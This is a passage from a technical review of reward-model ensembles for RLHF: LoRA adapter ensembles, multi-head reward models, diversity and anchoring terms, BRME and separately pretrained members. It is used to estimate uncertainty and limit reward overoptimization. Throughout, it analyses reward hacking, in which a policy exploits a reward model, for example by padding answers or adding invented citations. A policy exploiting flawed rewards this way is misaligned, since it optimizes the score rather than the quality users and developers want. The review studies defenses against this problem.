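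The PPO results are harder to interpret. The adapter ensemble did best on AlpacaEval, ahead of a single reward model and of a cheaper variant with only separate scoring layers. Although Zhang and colleagues report that they could not run PPO with the full ensemble, their results for PPO-trained policies on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, include a row for it:

| Reward model ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
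|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Separate scoring layers only | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The paper does not explain where that row came from. It may describe best-of-n answers or a smaller run that the text doesn't mention, so the table can't yet be cited as proof that adapters beat a full ensemble in PPO. The gap of 0.19 between adapters and the full ensemble is also small. If the ranges are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, the gap is about as large as its own standard error.

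Lower-confidence-bound scoring did about as well as the mean in these experiments. The members may have rarely disagreed in a useful way, or the policies may never have moved far enough for disagreement to matter.

### Training the adapters to differ

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) thought that adapters do not differ enough on their own. They initialized five adapters with different random values and found that the spread of the adapters' scores was a poor measure of uncertainty. They attributed this to each adapter learning only a small update to a shared model, which keeps the outputs more alike than those of separately fine-tuned models.

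Their remedy is a term in the training objective that rewards differences between the $A$ matrices. In each adapted layer, they stack the members' $A$ matrices on top of one another, so five adapters of rank 8 would give a matrix of 40 rows. The rank of this matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows, would be 8 if all the members had the same $A$ and 40 if no row could be built from the others.

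Rank is a bad training target because it only takes whole values. Two rows that differ slightly in direction already have rank 2, and moving them further apart doesn't change the rank, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Zhai and colleagues therefore use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches space along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, whereas their sum changes smoothly.

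The nuclear norm also grows if every entry gets bigger, so they divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table below shows two rank-1 members, each with an $A$ that is a single row of two numbers.

| Row of member 1 | Row of member 2 | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Divided by Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.41, 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
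| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.34, 0.45 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.26 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The rank stays at 2 from the second pair to the third, but the last column keeps rising as the angle between the rows grows.

The full objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_w)-\bar r(x,y_l)\big)\;+\;\gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert A^{(m)}\rVert_*}{\lVert A^{(m)}\rVert_F},$$

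where $\bar r$ is the mean of the members' scores, $A^{(m)}$ is the stacked matrix in layer $m$, and $\gamma$ sets how much difference counts. The first part depends only on the mean. Suppose one member scores the preferred response 3 points above the other response and a second member scores it 1 point below. Their mean margin is 1, and the pair adds 0.31 to the usual loss, exactly as if both had a margin of 1. With a separate loss for each member, the average would be 0.68. Training on the mean therefore lets members disagree about the training pairs at no cost, and some of the disagreement may say little about which responses are unfamiliar.

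*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty, gives each adapter in its ensemble a separate loss. To each loss it adds one term that keeps the adapter near its random starting values, to preserve diversity, and another that centres the scores on zero, so that different zero points don't inflate the standard deviation.

### A formula that merges the members

One equation in the paper by Zhai and colleagues conflicts with the rest of the method. It gives a layer's output as the average of the outputs with each adapter. Read literally, the equation merges the adapters in every layer, as the identity shown earlier implies, and leaves a single set of features for each response. The ensemble members could then differ only in their scoring layers, and if they shared one scoring layer, the standard deviation of their scores would always be zero.

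The training objective and the uncertainty formula both use a separate score for each ensemble member, though, and the measured uncertainty is not zero. Most likely, each adapter has its own pass through the whole network and the layer equation is loose notation. A reimplementation should follow the score formulas, because coding the layer equation as printed would produce a weight-averaged model.

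### Do different A matrices make different reward models?

The diversity term acts only on $A$, which may be the wrong matrix. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model with LoRA five times on the same task, from different random starts. The trained $B$ matrices were similar across runs. The $A$ matrices differed, and how similar two of them were depended on their starting values and hardly at all on the task. Most of the learning happened in $B$, and a frozen random $A$ worked nearly as well as a trained one.

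If reward models behave the same way, the members' $A$ matrices are already very different before the diversity term has any effect, because random rows with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular. For five adapters of rank 8 on a layer 4,096 wide (a hypothetical but typical case), the ratio in the objective starts within 1% of its maximum of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. The term could still stop the matrices from becoming more alike during training, but it can push them only slightly further apart.

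Different $A$ matrices also don't guarantee different behaviour. Suppose the two members in the last row of the table, with $A_1 = (1,0)$ and $A_2 = (0,1)$, both have $B = 1$, and the two features are always equal in the training data, so every input has the form $(t,t)$. Both adapters then output $t$, so the members agree completely despite having the highest possible diversity score. Zhu and colleagues show more generally that when the inputs vary along no more than $r$ directions, almost any random $A$ can reproduce the effect of a trained adapter, given a suitable $B$.

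The same example provides the best argument for the method. On the unfamiliar input $(1,0)$, where the two features differ, the two members output 1 and 0. Members that rely on different features can agree wherever those features vary together and disagree as soon as they don't. A developer wants this disagreement when a policy starts producing responses unlike the training data. Whether it occurs in a real reward model depends on which features the adapters use, which cannot be determined from a norm on $A$.

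### Accuracy and calibration

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts, they used a 350-million-parameter reward model from Meta's OPT family and relabelled the preference data with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. For helpful dialogue, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model and kept Anthropic's human labels. The diverse ensemble's trainable parameters amounted to only 4.53% of the OPT model's total and 1.25% of Llama 2's.

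| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | One reward model, fully fine-tuned | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT-350M | Five adapters | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT-350M | Five adapters with diversity term | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | One reward model, fully fine-tuned | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 7B | Five adapters | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 7B | Five adapters with diversity term | 0.720 | 0.485 |

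Results barely changed on the small model. On Llama 2, five adapters raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and the diversity term added one more. The table has no error bars, so the gain from the diversity term could be due to chance.

The calibration column is less informative than it looks. Calibration error normally measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that always assigned 50% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2, so a value near 0.5 would be very poor. The strange values may come from how Zhai and colleagues grouped the test pairs. They sorted the pairs by the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so nearly every group contains only correct predictions or only wrong ones.

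A perfectly calibrated model that is always 70% confident is right 70% of the time. In the group of pairs it gets right, accuracy is 100% and confidence is 70%. In the group it gets wrong, accuracy is 0% and the model gives the preferred response a 30% chance. The calibration error is 0.3 in both groups, when it should be zero. Zhai and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that the largest difference in the test set meant 99% confidence, which pushes confidence on most pairs towards 50% and the error towards 0.5. For comparison, *RewardUQ*, which counts each pair in both orders, found errors below 0.1 for its methods, including adapter ensembles.

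The paper's accuracy comparison also has gaps. It tests five adapters against one fully fine-tuned reward model, so both the number of members and the training method differ. Testing a single adapter would have shown how much of the gain comes from LoRA alone, since training fewer parameters can reduce overfitting. Testing five fully fine-tuned models as an ensemble would have shown how much the shared backbone reduces diversity. Without these tests, the results support adapters over a single reward model but don't show whether they match the ensemble they are meant to replace.

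### Optimizing against the adapters

Zhai and colleagues then trained policies against both adapter ensembles and tracked the standard deviation of the members' scores. With the plain ensemble, the standard deviation rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. After that, it no longer separated good responses from those of an overoptimized policy, though overoptimization appeared at a KL divergence of roughly 50 to 100. With the diversity term, the standard deviation kept rising gradually over the whole range.

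So the plain adapters did disagree, and quite early, but their disagreement stopped being informative when it was most needed. This fits the argument about unfamiliar features better than it fits the idea that the adapters were too alike. However, each ensemble guided its own policy, so the two curves are based on different responses.

Averaging the scores of the diverse ensemble was not enough to prevent overoptimization. On the summarization task, over four seeds, the ensemble's mean score kept climbing while the gold reward fell. Zhai and colleagues then trained the policy on

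$$\bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(u(x,y)-\bar u\big),$$

where $u$ is the members' standard deviation and $\bar u$ is its average over all the responses so far. This is lower-confidence-bound scoring with a running average added back, so that only responses with more than the usual disagreement lose reward. The decline in gold reward disappeared. The proxy score ended lower than before and the gold reward higher.

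Zhai and colleagues wanted this penalty because the ordinary KL penalty can increase the reward for a bad response. This happens when the policy produces a response that has become less likely than it was under the starting model, which makes the logarithm in the penalty negative. The KL penalty then does not offset the error of a reward model that wrongly gives the response a high score. They squared the logarithm so that it could not go negative, and relied on the members' disagreement to identify unfamiliar responses.

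The result agrees with the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, in which mean scoring also did worst under noisy labels. It seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who saw no difference between the mean and the lower confidence bound, but the two papers measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted wins on AlpacaEval, whereas Zhai and colleagues kept optimizing their policy until the gold reward fell. A penalty on disagreement can show a benefit only when the reward would otherwise fall.

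Policies trained with the penalty also earned a higher gold reward than policies from ordinary RLHF on both tasks. But the ordinary RLHF baseline used one fully fine-tuned reward model, so this comparison has the same gap as the accuracy table. In the dialogue task, the gold model had 3 billion parameters, while the reward model it was used to evaluate had 7 billion. Zhai and colleagues chose the smaller model because it had been trained on more preference data.

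### Using the disagreement to collect labels

Later work updates the adapter ensemble as the policy trains. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three reward adapters on Google's Gemma models, with 2 or 7 billion parameters, and used their mean score for PPO. They recorded the policy's responses and kept the half on which the adapters' scores varied most. From that half, they kept the responses they estimated from gradients would affect the policy most, leaving a quarter of the original set. They had GPT-4 grade these from 1 to 5, trained the adapters on the grades, and then trained the policy again.

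A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model supplied the gold reward. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the method reached 0.91 on helpfulness, compared with 0.79 when GPT-4 graded a random quarter of the responses and 0.64 for ordinary PPO without new labels. Most of the improvement over ordinary PPO came from new labels, which any reward model could use. The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is some evidence that disagreement among adapters helps find responses worth labelling, though the gradient filter also contributed.

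Conservative scoring without new labels gave mixed results in the same experiments. With three members on the 7-billion-parameter model, the lower confidence bound reached 0.70 and a variance penalty reached 0.73, both better than ordinary PPO. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the two methods reached 0.59 and 0.56, below the 0.62 of both ordinary PPO and the policy before any reinforcement learning. Small differences in these tables deserve little trust. When Sun and colleagues swapped 20% of the preference labels, the variance penalty's score on the smaller model rose from 0.56 to 0.60, and there is no good reason for wrong labels to help.

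### How much diversity a shared backbone allows

None of these papers measured how much diversity an adapter ensemble loses compared with separately trained models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured this for small language models that predict text. Its measure, called spread, is how far pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss below the members' average loss. It is zero if the members all predict the same thing.

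They took a model five-eighths of the way through training and continued from there in two ways. Pairs that kept training all their parameters, on the same data in a different order, ended with about 25% to 38% of the spread of independently trained models. Pairs that trained only LoRA adapters had a quarter to half of that, or very roughly a tenth of the spread of independently trained models. Even with the rank raised to half the layer's width, the LoRA pairs had less than half the spread of the pairs that trained all their parameters.

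These language models had at most 170 million parameters and were not reward models. Reward adapters also get new scoring layers with their own random starting values, which makes them differ in a way the language models did not. They would probably still show a loss, though perhaps of a different size. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise notes recent results in which ensembles of separately trained adapters improve little on methods that explore the neighbourhood of a single solution.

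Training members to differ can also make them worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one fully trained model for predicting differently from its partner, which raised the spread to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former level. However, the members got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit. Accuracy on Llama 2 instead rose when Zhai and colleagues added their diversity term. That term acts on weights rather than predictions, so it may harm the members less but also diversify them less.

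*POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of LoRA policies and reports two other ways to make adapters differ. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 made the policies' outputs more diverse, as did giving each policy its own random weights on the training samples, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. Reward adapters could weight preference pairs the same way, but each adapter would then give zero weight to about 37% of the pairs, which matters when human labels are scarce.

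## The case for several output heads on one model

An adapter ensemble stores one backbone but runs it once for every member. A multi-head reward model runs it only once, and k scoring layers, or heads, each turn the resulting features into a reward:

$$r_i(x,y) = v_i^{\top}\,h(x,y), \qquad i = 1,\dots,k$$

All members share the features $h$, so they can differ only in their weights $v_i$, and each extra member adds almost no computation or storage. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put ten heads on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each head has 2,048 weights, for a total of 20,480. The whole ensemble takes 9.34 GB on disk, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten separate reward models.

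Some reward models have several heads so that each can score a different quality. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains language models to ask good research questions, has one head per objective on a frozen language model. Such heads ought to disagree, since a response can, for example, be safe but unhelpful. In a multi-head ensemble, by contrast, every head estimates the same preference, so once the heads share a zero point, a difference between two scores means that at least one is wrong.

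### Three heads against three full reward models

Ahmed and colleagues compared this design with a full ensemble. Their policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and their gold model had 6.7 billion, all from the OPT family. The preference data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, with 25% label noise. They ran PPO against a single reward model, a full ensemble of three, and one model with three heads, using three seeds for each. Both ensembles took the lowest of their three scores as the reward. The runs lasted 15 epochs. A table of settings lists 4, but that may be the number of passes PPO made over each batch.

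With the single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model did better and reached a gold reward similar to the full ensemble's. It also needed only one epoch of reward training, while each full reward model needed three, so the full ensemble took nine epochs of backbone training.

When Ahmed and colleagues trained the full ensemble for only one epoch, it no longer prevented overoptimization. Separate models should differ more than heads that share all their features, so if diversity were the whole explanation, the full ensemble should have done at least as well as the multi-head model after the same amount of training. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the multi-head design better handles features that the preference data leaves underspecified, but they did not test this.

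The evidence is limited to one dataset and one small model size, and the paper reports curves rather than win rates. The choice of three heads also has weak support. Ahmed and colleagues say that Coste and colleagues found no gain from a fourth or fifth ensemble member, but that study found four members noticeably better than three. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that more heads might add noise rather than useful diversity, but they show no results for more than three.

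They also misdescribe an earlier negative result, citing *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) as finding that disagreement among heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to error. That study in fact used separate copies of a language model, each fully fine-tuned on its own resampled data. The result is therefore a warning about full ensembles and leaves open whether heads do any better.

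### The mean of linear heads is one linear head

Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of three heads on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model they used for their adapters. They trained the backbone and heads together, and warned that sharing the whole transformer might considerably limit diversity. The heads beat a single reward model but did worse than the adapters in both best-of-n selection and PPO.

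It is not obvious why the heads beat a single reward model at all, because averaging linear heads gives another linear head:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i^{\top}h(x,y) = \bar v^{\top}h(x,y), \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i$$

With mean scoring, the three-headed model is exactly an ordinary reward model whose scoring layer is $\bar v$, so any improvement must come from how training produced $\bar v$ and the backbone. For example, the random starting values of the three heads may partly cancel in the average. A developer could get much the same effect by starting a single head near zero.

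Linear heads can act as an ensemble only if the scoring rule uses the differences between them, as the minimum and the lower confidence bound do. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower confidence bound did no better than the mean, so the disagreement between their heads had no visible benefit.

### Where the differences come from

The easiest case to analyse is a frozen backbone. For one training pair, let $\Delta = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes a head by

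$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(v^{\top}\Delta)\big)\,\Delta.$$

Each training step adds a multiple of some $\Delta$ to the head, so the trained head equals its random starting value plus a combination of the training differences. If no training pair differs in a certain direction, the head keeps its starting value in that direction.

Suppose a backbone produces two features. The first rises with how thorough an answer looks, and the second with the number of invented citations. No response in the training data contains invented citations, so the responses in each pair differ only in the first feature. Three heads start with random weights and train until each gives the first feature a weight of 2. Their weights on the second feature stay at their random starting values of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.6.

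| Response | Features | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar good answer | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Same answer with invented citations | (1, 2) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Padded answer | (3, 0) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The heads give similar scores to the familiar answer and different scores to the one with invented citations, so using the lowest score steers the policy away from the citations. But the heads have learned nothing about citations, and their scores would have differed just as much if the second feature had measured a harmless novelty or even an improvement.

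There is also a way to calculate this uncertainty without training several heads. *RewardUQ* includes a method with one linear head and the uncertainty estimate

$$u = \sqrt{h^{\top}H^{-1}h}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum \Delta\Delta^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The estimate is high for features that point in directions where training pairs rarely differed. With 100 pairs that each have $\Delta = (1,0)$, and with $\lambda = 1$, the estimates for the three responses in the table are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3. The formula therefore flags the same response as the three heads do.

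Real preference data is messier than this example, and tens of thousands of pairs with 2,048 features will probably differ at least slightly in every direction. The loss for a linear head is also convex, so it has no separate valleys where different heads could settle. If the pairs cover every direction and no head can classify them all correctly, there is exactly one best head, and training leads to it from every starting point. The heads then differ only because training stops before they reach it. Their starting values last longest in the directions where the pairs differ least, because the weights move most slowly there.

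Banerjee and colleagues stopped early enough for the starting values to matter. They first trained the Gemma model with one head, then froze the backbone, added nine more heads, and trained all ten for 2,060 steps. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by about the learning rate per step at most. With a peak learning rate of 0.00001 that declined during training, a weight could move by roughly 0.01 in total. Random starting weights for a layer of this width are usually about that large. (AdamW also scales each weight's step separately, so the argument about directions is exact only for plain gradient descent.)

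### When minimum scoring picks the same head every time

The ten heads on the Gemma model differed much more in their absolute scores than in their preferences. For each test pair, Banerjee and colleagues measured the variance across heads of the preferred response's score, and the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The medians for four groups of test pairs were:

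| Test pairs | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A likely reason is that the preference loss ignores constants added to every score, so each head keeps the random offset it started with.

This is a problem for minimum scoring. If heads differ only by constants $c_i$ added to the same score $s(x,y)$, then

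$$\min_i\,\big(s(x,y)+c_i\big) = s(x,y) + \min_i c_i,$$

and the head with the lowest offset supplies every reward. The policy is then training against a single reward model. Developers can avoid this by recentring each head's scores, or with a centring term in the loss like the one in *RewardUQ*. Ahmed and colleagues describe taking a plain minimum and mention no recentring, so one head may have supplied most of the reward in their experiments.

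### When the backbone is wrong

The padded answer in the earlier table is worse than the familiar one, but all three heads give it 6.0. The backbone represents padding as extra thoroughness, which every head learned to reward. More heads would give the same score, and neither the minimum nor the standard deviation would show a problem. Weight averaging cannot remove this kind of shared error either, but the error is more likely here because the heads share all their features.

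Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can identify a shared error. They write each score as true quality plus an error, $r_i = q + e_i$. For any quantity $g$ that varies from response to response, the same scores also equal

$$r_i = (q+g) + (e_i - g).$$

In the second reading, the response is better by $g$ and every member's error is lower by $g$, yet the scores are identical. A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell the two readings apart, such as human labels or an answer that a program can check, or a further assumption about the errors. The proof covers any ensemble, including one of separately trained models. Using a multi-head model changes how much of the error the members are likely to share.

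Heads that differ also provide only limited protection. Suppose training never changed the heads' weights on some feature, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. With three heads, the chance that all the weights have the same sign is one in four. If they do, the policy can raise even the minimum score by moving that feature in one direction. With ten heads the chance falls to 1 in 512, which is a reason to use more than three, since extra heads add little computation. But when there are many more features than heads, some combination of features nearly always raises every score, and the policy can exploit it if it can write responses that produce that combination.

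The quality of the features also limits accuracy. In *RewardUQ*, 20 small heads on frozen backbones did much better when the backbone came from a reward model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. On general-purpose language models, they did worse than adapters, which can change the features. For their second ensemble, Banerjee and colleagues put 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and fully fine-tuned it on about 9,200 human-labelled pairs. On average, the heads scored the preferred response higher only 58.6% of the time.

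Fine-tuning the backbone along with the heads, as Ahmed and Zhang and their colleagues did, makes it harder to explain why the heads differ, because gradients from all the heads change the same features. Training can lower the loss by moving the features of preferred responses in a direction that every head already scores highly, so the heads can come to agree on the training data while their weights hardly change. Random differences between the heads can survive, but any mistake that training builds into the features affects every head.

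### Weight decay and anchoring

Weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting, can remove the remaining differences between heads. At each step it shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the decay strength. A weight that receives no gradient therefore keeps only $(1-\eta w)^T$ of its starting value after $T$ steps.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.1 and 2,000 steps, only 14% of the starting value is left. If the three heads in the earlier example kept their weight of 2 on the first feature, they would then score the answer with invented citations at about 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 instead of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.8, and the disagreement that served as a warning would almost disappear. The effect depends heavily on the settings. Zhang and colleagues used no weight decay, and Banerjee and colleagues used so little that a starting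 value would have shrunk by only about 0.001%.

*Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the resulting dilemma. Without regularization, the members may overfit the data. Regularization towards zero prevents this but makes the members too alike in regions without data. The proposed solution is to pull each member towards its own random point, called an anchor:

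$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}(v_i) + \lambda\,\lVert v_i - v_i^{(0)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss and $v_i^{(0)}$ is the anchor, which for reward heads is normally the starting value. In a direction with no training differences, the head stays at its anchor. In other directions it settles on a compromise between the anchor and the data. Because each head has a different anchor, the heads remain different however long they train. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), a fuller account of the method, draws the anchors separately from the starting values, so the anchors rather than the starting values keep the members different.

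Several reward models use this idea. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) maintains diversity by penalizing movement away from the initial parameters. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) does the same for small neural-network heads on a frozen transformer. Its printed formula subtracts the penalty, so anyone who minimizes it as a loss should check the sign. The wrong sign would push the heads away from their initial parameters.

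The strength of anchoring needs tuning. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) found that anchored image classifiers performed poorly at the original strength of 1, and used 0.4 or 0.1 depending on the dataset. In *RewardUQ*, a search over settings selected a nonzero strength for eight of ten backbones. Anchoring therefore seems useful for reward heads, but it only preserves random differences between them and cannot make those differences reflect the quality of a response.

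### Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate multi-head model called Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles (BRME). Each of its five heads predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the reward, so the model represents uncertainty within each head as well as between heads.

Training has two stages. The first produces an ordinary reward model with one head. For each training pair, this model gives a probability $\hat p$ that the preferred response is better, and the second stage turns the probability into a target score:

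$$t = \alpha\big(\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale. If $\hat p$ is 0.9, the target is $0.4\alpha$ for the preferred response and $-0.4\alpha$ for the rejected one. A head's score is $\mu_i + a\sigma_i$, where $a$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and training reduces the squared distance between the score and the target. Each head trains on a different random fifth of the data.

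This design avoids the problem of random offsets, because the targets fix each head's zero point and scale. The separate data can also make the heads differ even in directions that the training pairs cover. However, all five heads learn to imitate the same first-stage model. If that model overrates long answers, the targets contain the error and every head learns it.

The predicted standard deviation is also harder to interpret than it appears. Averaged over $a$, the loss for one response is

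$$(\mu_i - t)^2 + \sigma_i^2.$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma_i$ is zero, however badly $\mu_i$ fits the target. Yan and colleagues argue that a small $\sigma_i$ shows confidence because further training keeps reducing it. Since training reduces $\sigma_i$ on the kinds of responses in the data, a small value may indicate that a response is familiar, but it does not measure how accurate the head is on such responses.

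To score a response, BRME takes the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation as the nominal reward, $\hat r$, and combines it with the lowest score from any head:

$$R = w\,\hat r + (1-w)\,\min_i r_i$$

With $w = 1$ the policy trains on the nominal reward alone, and with $w = 0$ it trains on the minimum alone. Values in between are meant to limit the damage from an overconfident head without making the reward too conservative.

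Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO at six values of $w$ and tested it on 16 benchmarks. They report that after 800 steps, $w = 0.4$ gave an average improvement of 2.42% over $w = 1$. On the 15 benchmarks with an accuracy score, the average gain was about 1.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 36.2% with $w = 0.4$ and 31.5% with $w = 1$. Using only the minimum gave an average gain of about 1.0 point over $w = 1$, so the nominal reward had added very little by then.

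In a separate comparison, training on the minimum of the heads' rewards beat training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and training on the mean fell between the two. This supports conservative scoring, but the results have no error bars and many of the differences are under one point. The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so unlike a gold-reward test, they cannot show whether responses got worse while their reward kept rising.

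Yan and colleagues acknowledge that BRME cannot fully prevent reward hacking when all the heads make similar errors. As a next step, they propose combining reward models built on different language models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2 and Baichuan2. They compared the scores of five such models, ranging from 8 to 177 billion parameters, but did not run PPO with the combination because it required too much computation.

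## The case for members with separate pretraining

Yan and colleagues propose combining reward models built on different language models. This addresses a weakness of weight averaging, adapters and multiple heads, in which every member starts from the same pretrained model and is likely to inherit its errors.

The strongest evidence that separate pretraining matters comes from *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who pretrained their own language models several times to find out how much an ensemble loses when its members share pretraining. They start from a general problem with judging models by test accuracy.

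### Underspecification

Suppose the more thorough answer in a training pair is nearly always the longer one. A reward model that rewards thoroughness and one that rewards length will have about the same test accuracy. The difference between them will appear only when a policy starts padding its answers.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which of these models training returns.

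Some of those choices happen during pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues took five BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each one 20 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on harder tests that added misspelled words or irrelevant phrases, and on many of these tests some pretrained models gave systematically better results than others.

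The same happened when the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some models relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. Models with the same pretraining tended to rely on them to a similar degree.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the data favour the wrong rule. If labelers prefer longer answers, the reward model with the best test accuracy has to reward length, and every training run will produce the same fault. Separate pretraining can make members differ where the data fit more than one rule, but it cannot correct a wrong rule that they all learn from the labels.

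### Twenty-five reward models from five pretrainings

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

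They built two kinds of full ensemble from these, each with five members. In one, every member was pretrained separately, while in the other, all five came from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The second kind is a generous stand-in for the cheap substitutes, because each member is a complete model with all its parameters fine-tuned separately, whereas members built from adapters or heads share more.

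Eisenstein and colleagues used three tasks. Two of them, helpful dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts, used human preference labels, and for these they added a centring term to the loss, like the one in *RewardUQ*. In the third, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward model predicted whether the article supported the summary.

Within each task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same test accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, for example, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. To test whether the models' scores also matched on unusual responses, Eisenstein and colleagues took the summary that one model scored highest out of 64 and scored it with the others. The table shows how much higher the chosen summary scored than a random one.

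| Reward model scoring the chosen summary | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 1.39 | 2.12 | 2.21 |
| Others with the same pretraining | 1.32 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Others with different pretraining | 1.11 | 1.56 | 1.68 |

At 3 billion parameters, reward models with different pretraining reduced the apparent gain by 0.53 points, compared with 0.25 for models with the same pretraining. At the two smaller sizes, models with the same pretraining reduced it by less than a third as much as the others. Checking a reward model against another with the same pretraining therefore misses much of the overestimate. The 2022 study *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* had already suggested shared pretraining as a reason for its ensemble's poor results.

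### What separate pretraining added

Eisenstein and colleagues next used the ensembles for best-of-n selection, with n = 64 for Reddit summaries and n = 32 for dialogue. A larger T5 reward model judged how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy. With mean scoring, the win rates were:

| Task | Member size | One reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
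|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Separate pretraining gave the best result in every row. On Reddit summaries, switching from shared to separate pretraining helped more than going from one reward model to five with shared pretraining. On dialogue, the switch helped less, and most of the improvement came from having five members, however they were pretrained. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, judge the results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Its judgments confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining on Reddit summaries but showed no significant difference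 between the two kinds of ensemble on dialogue.

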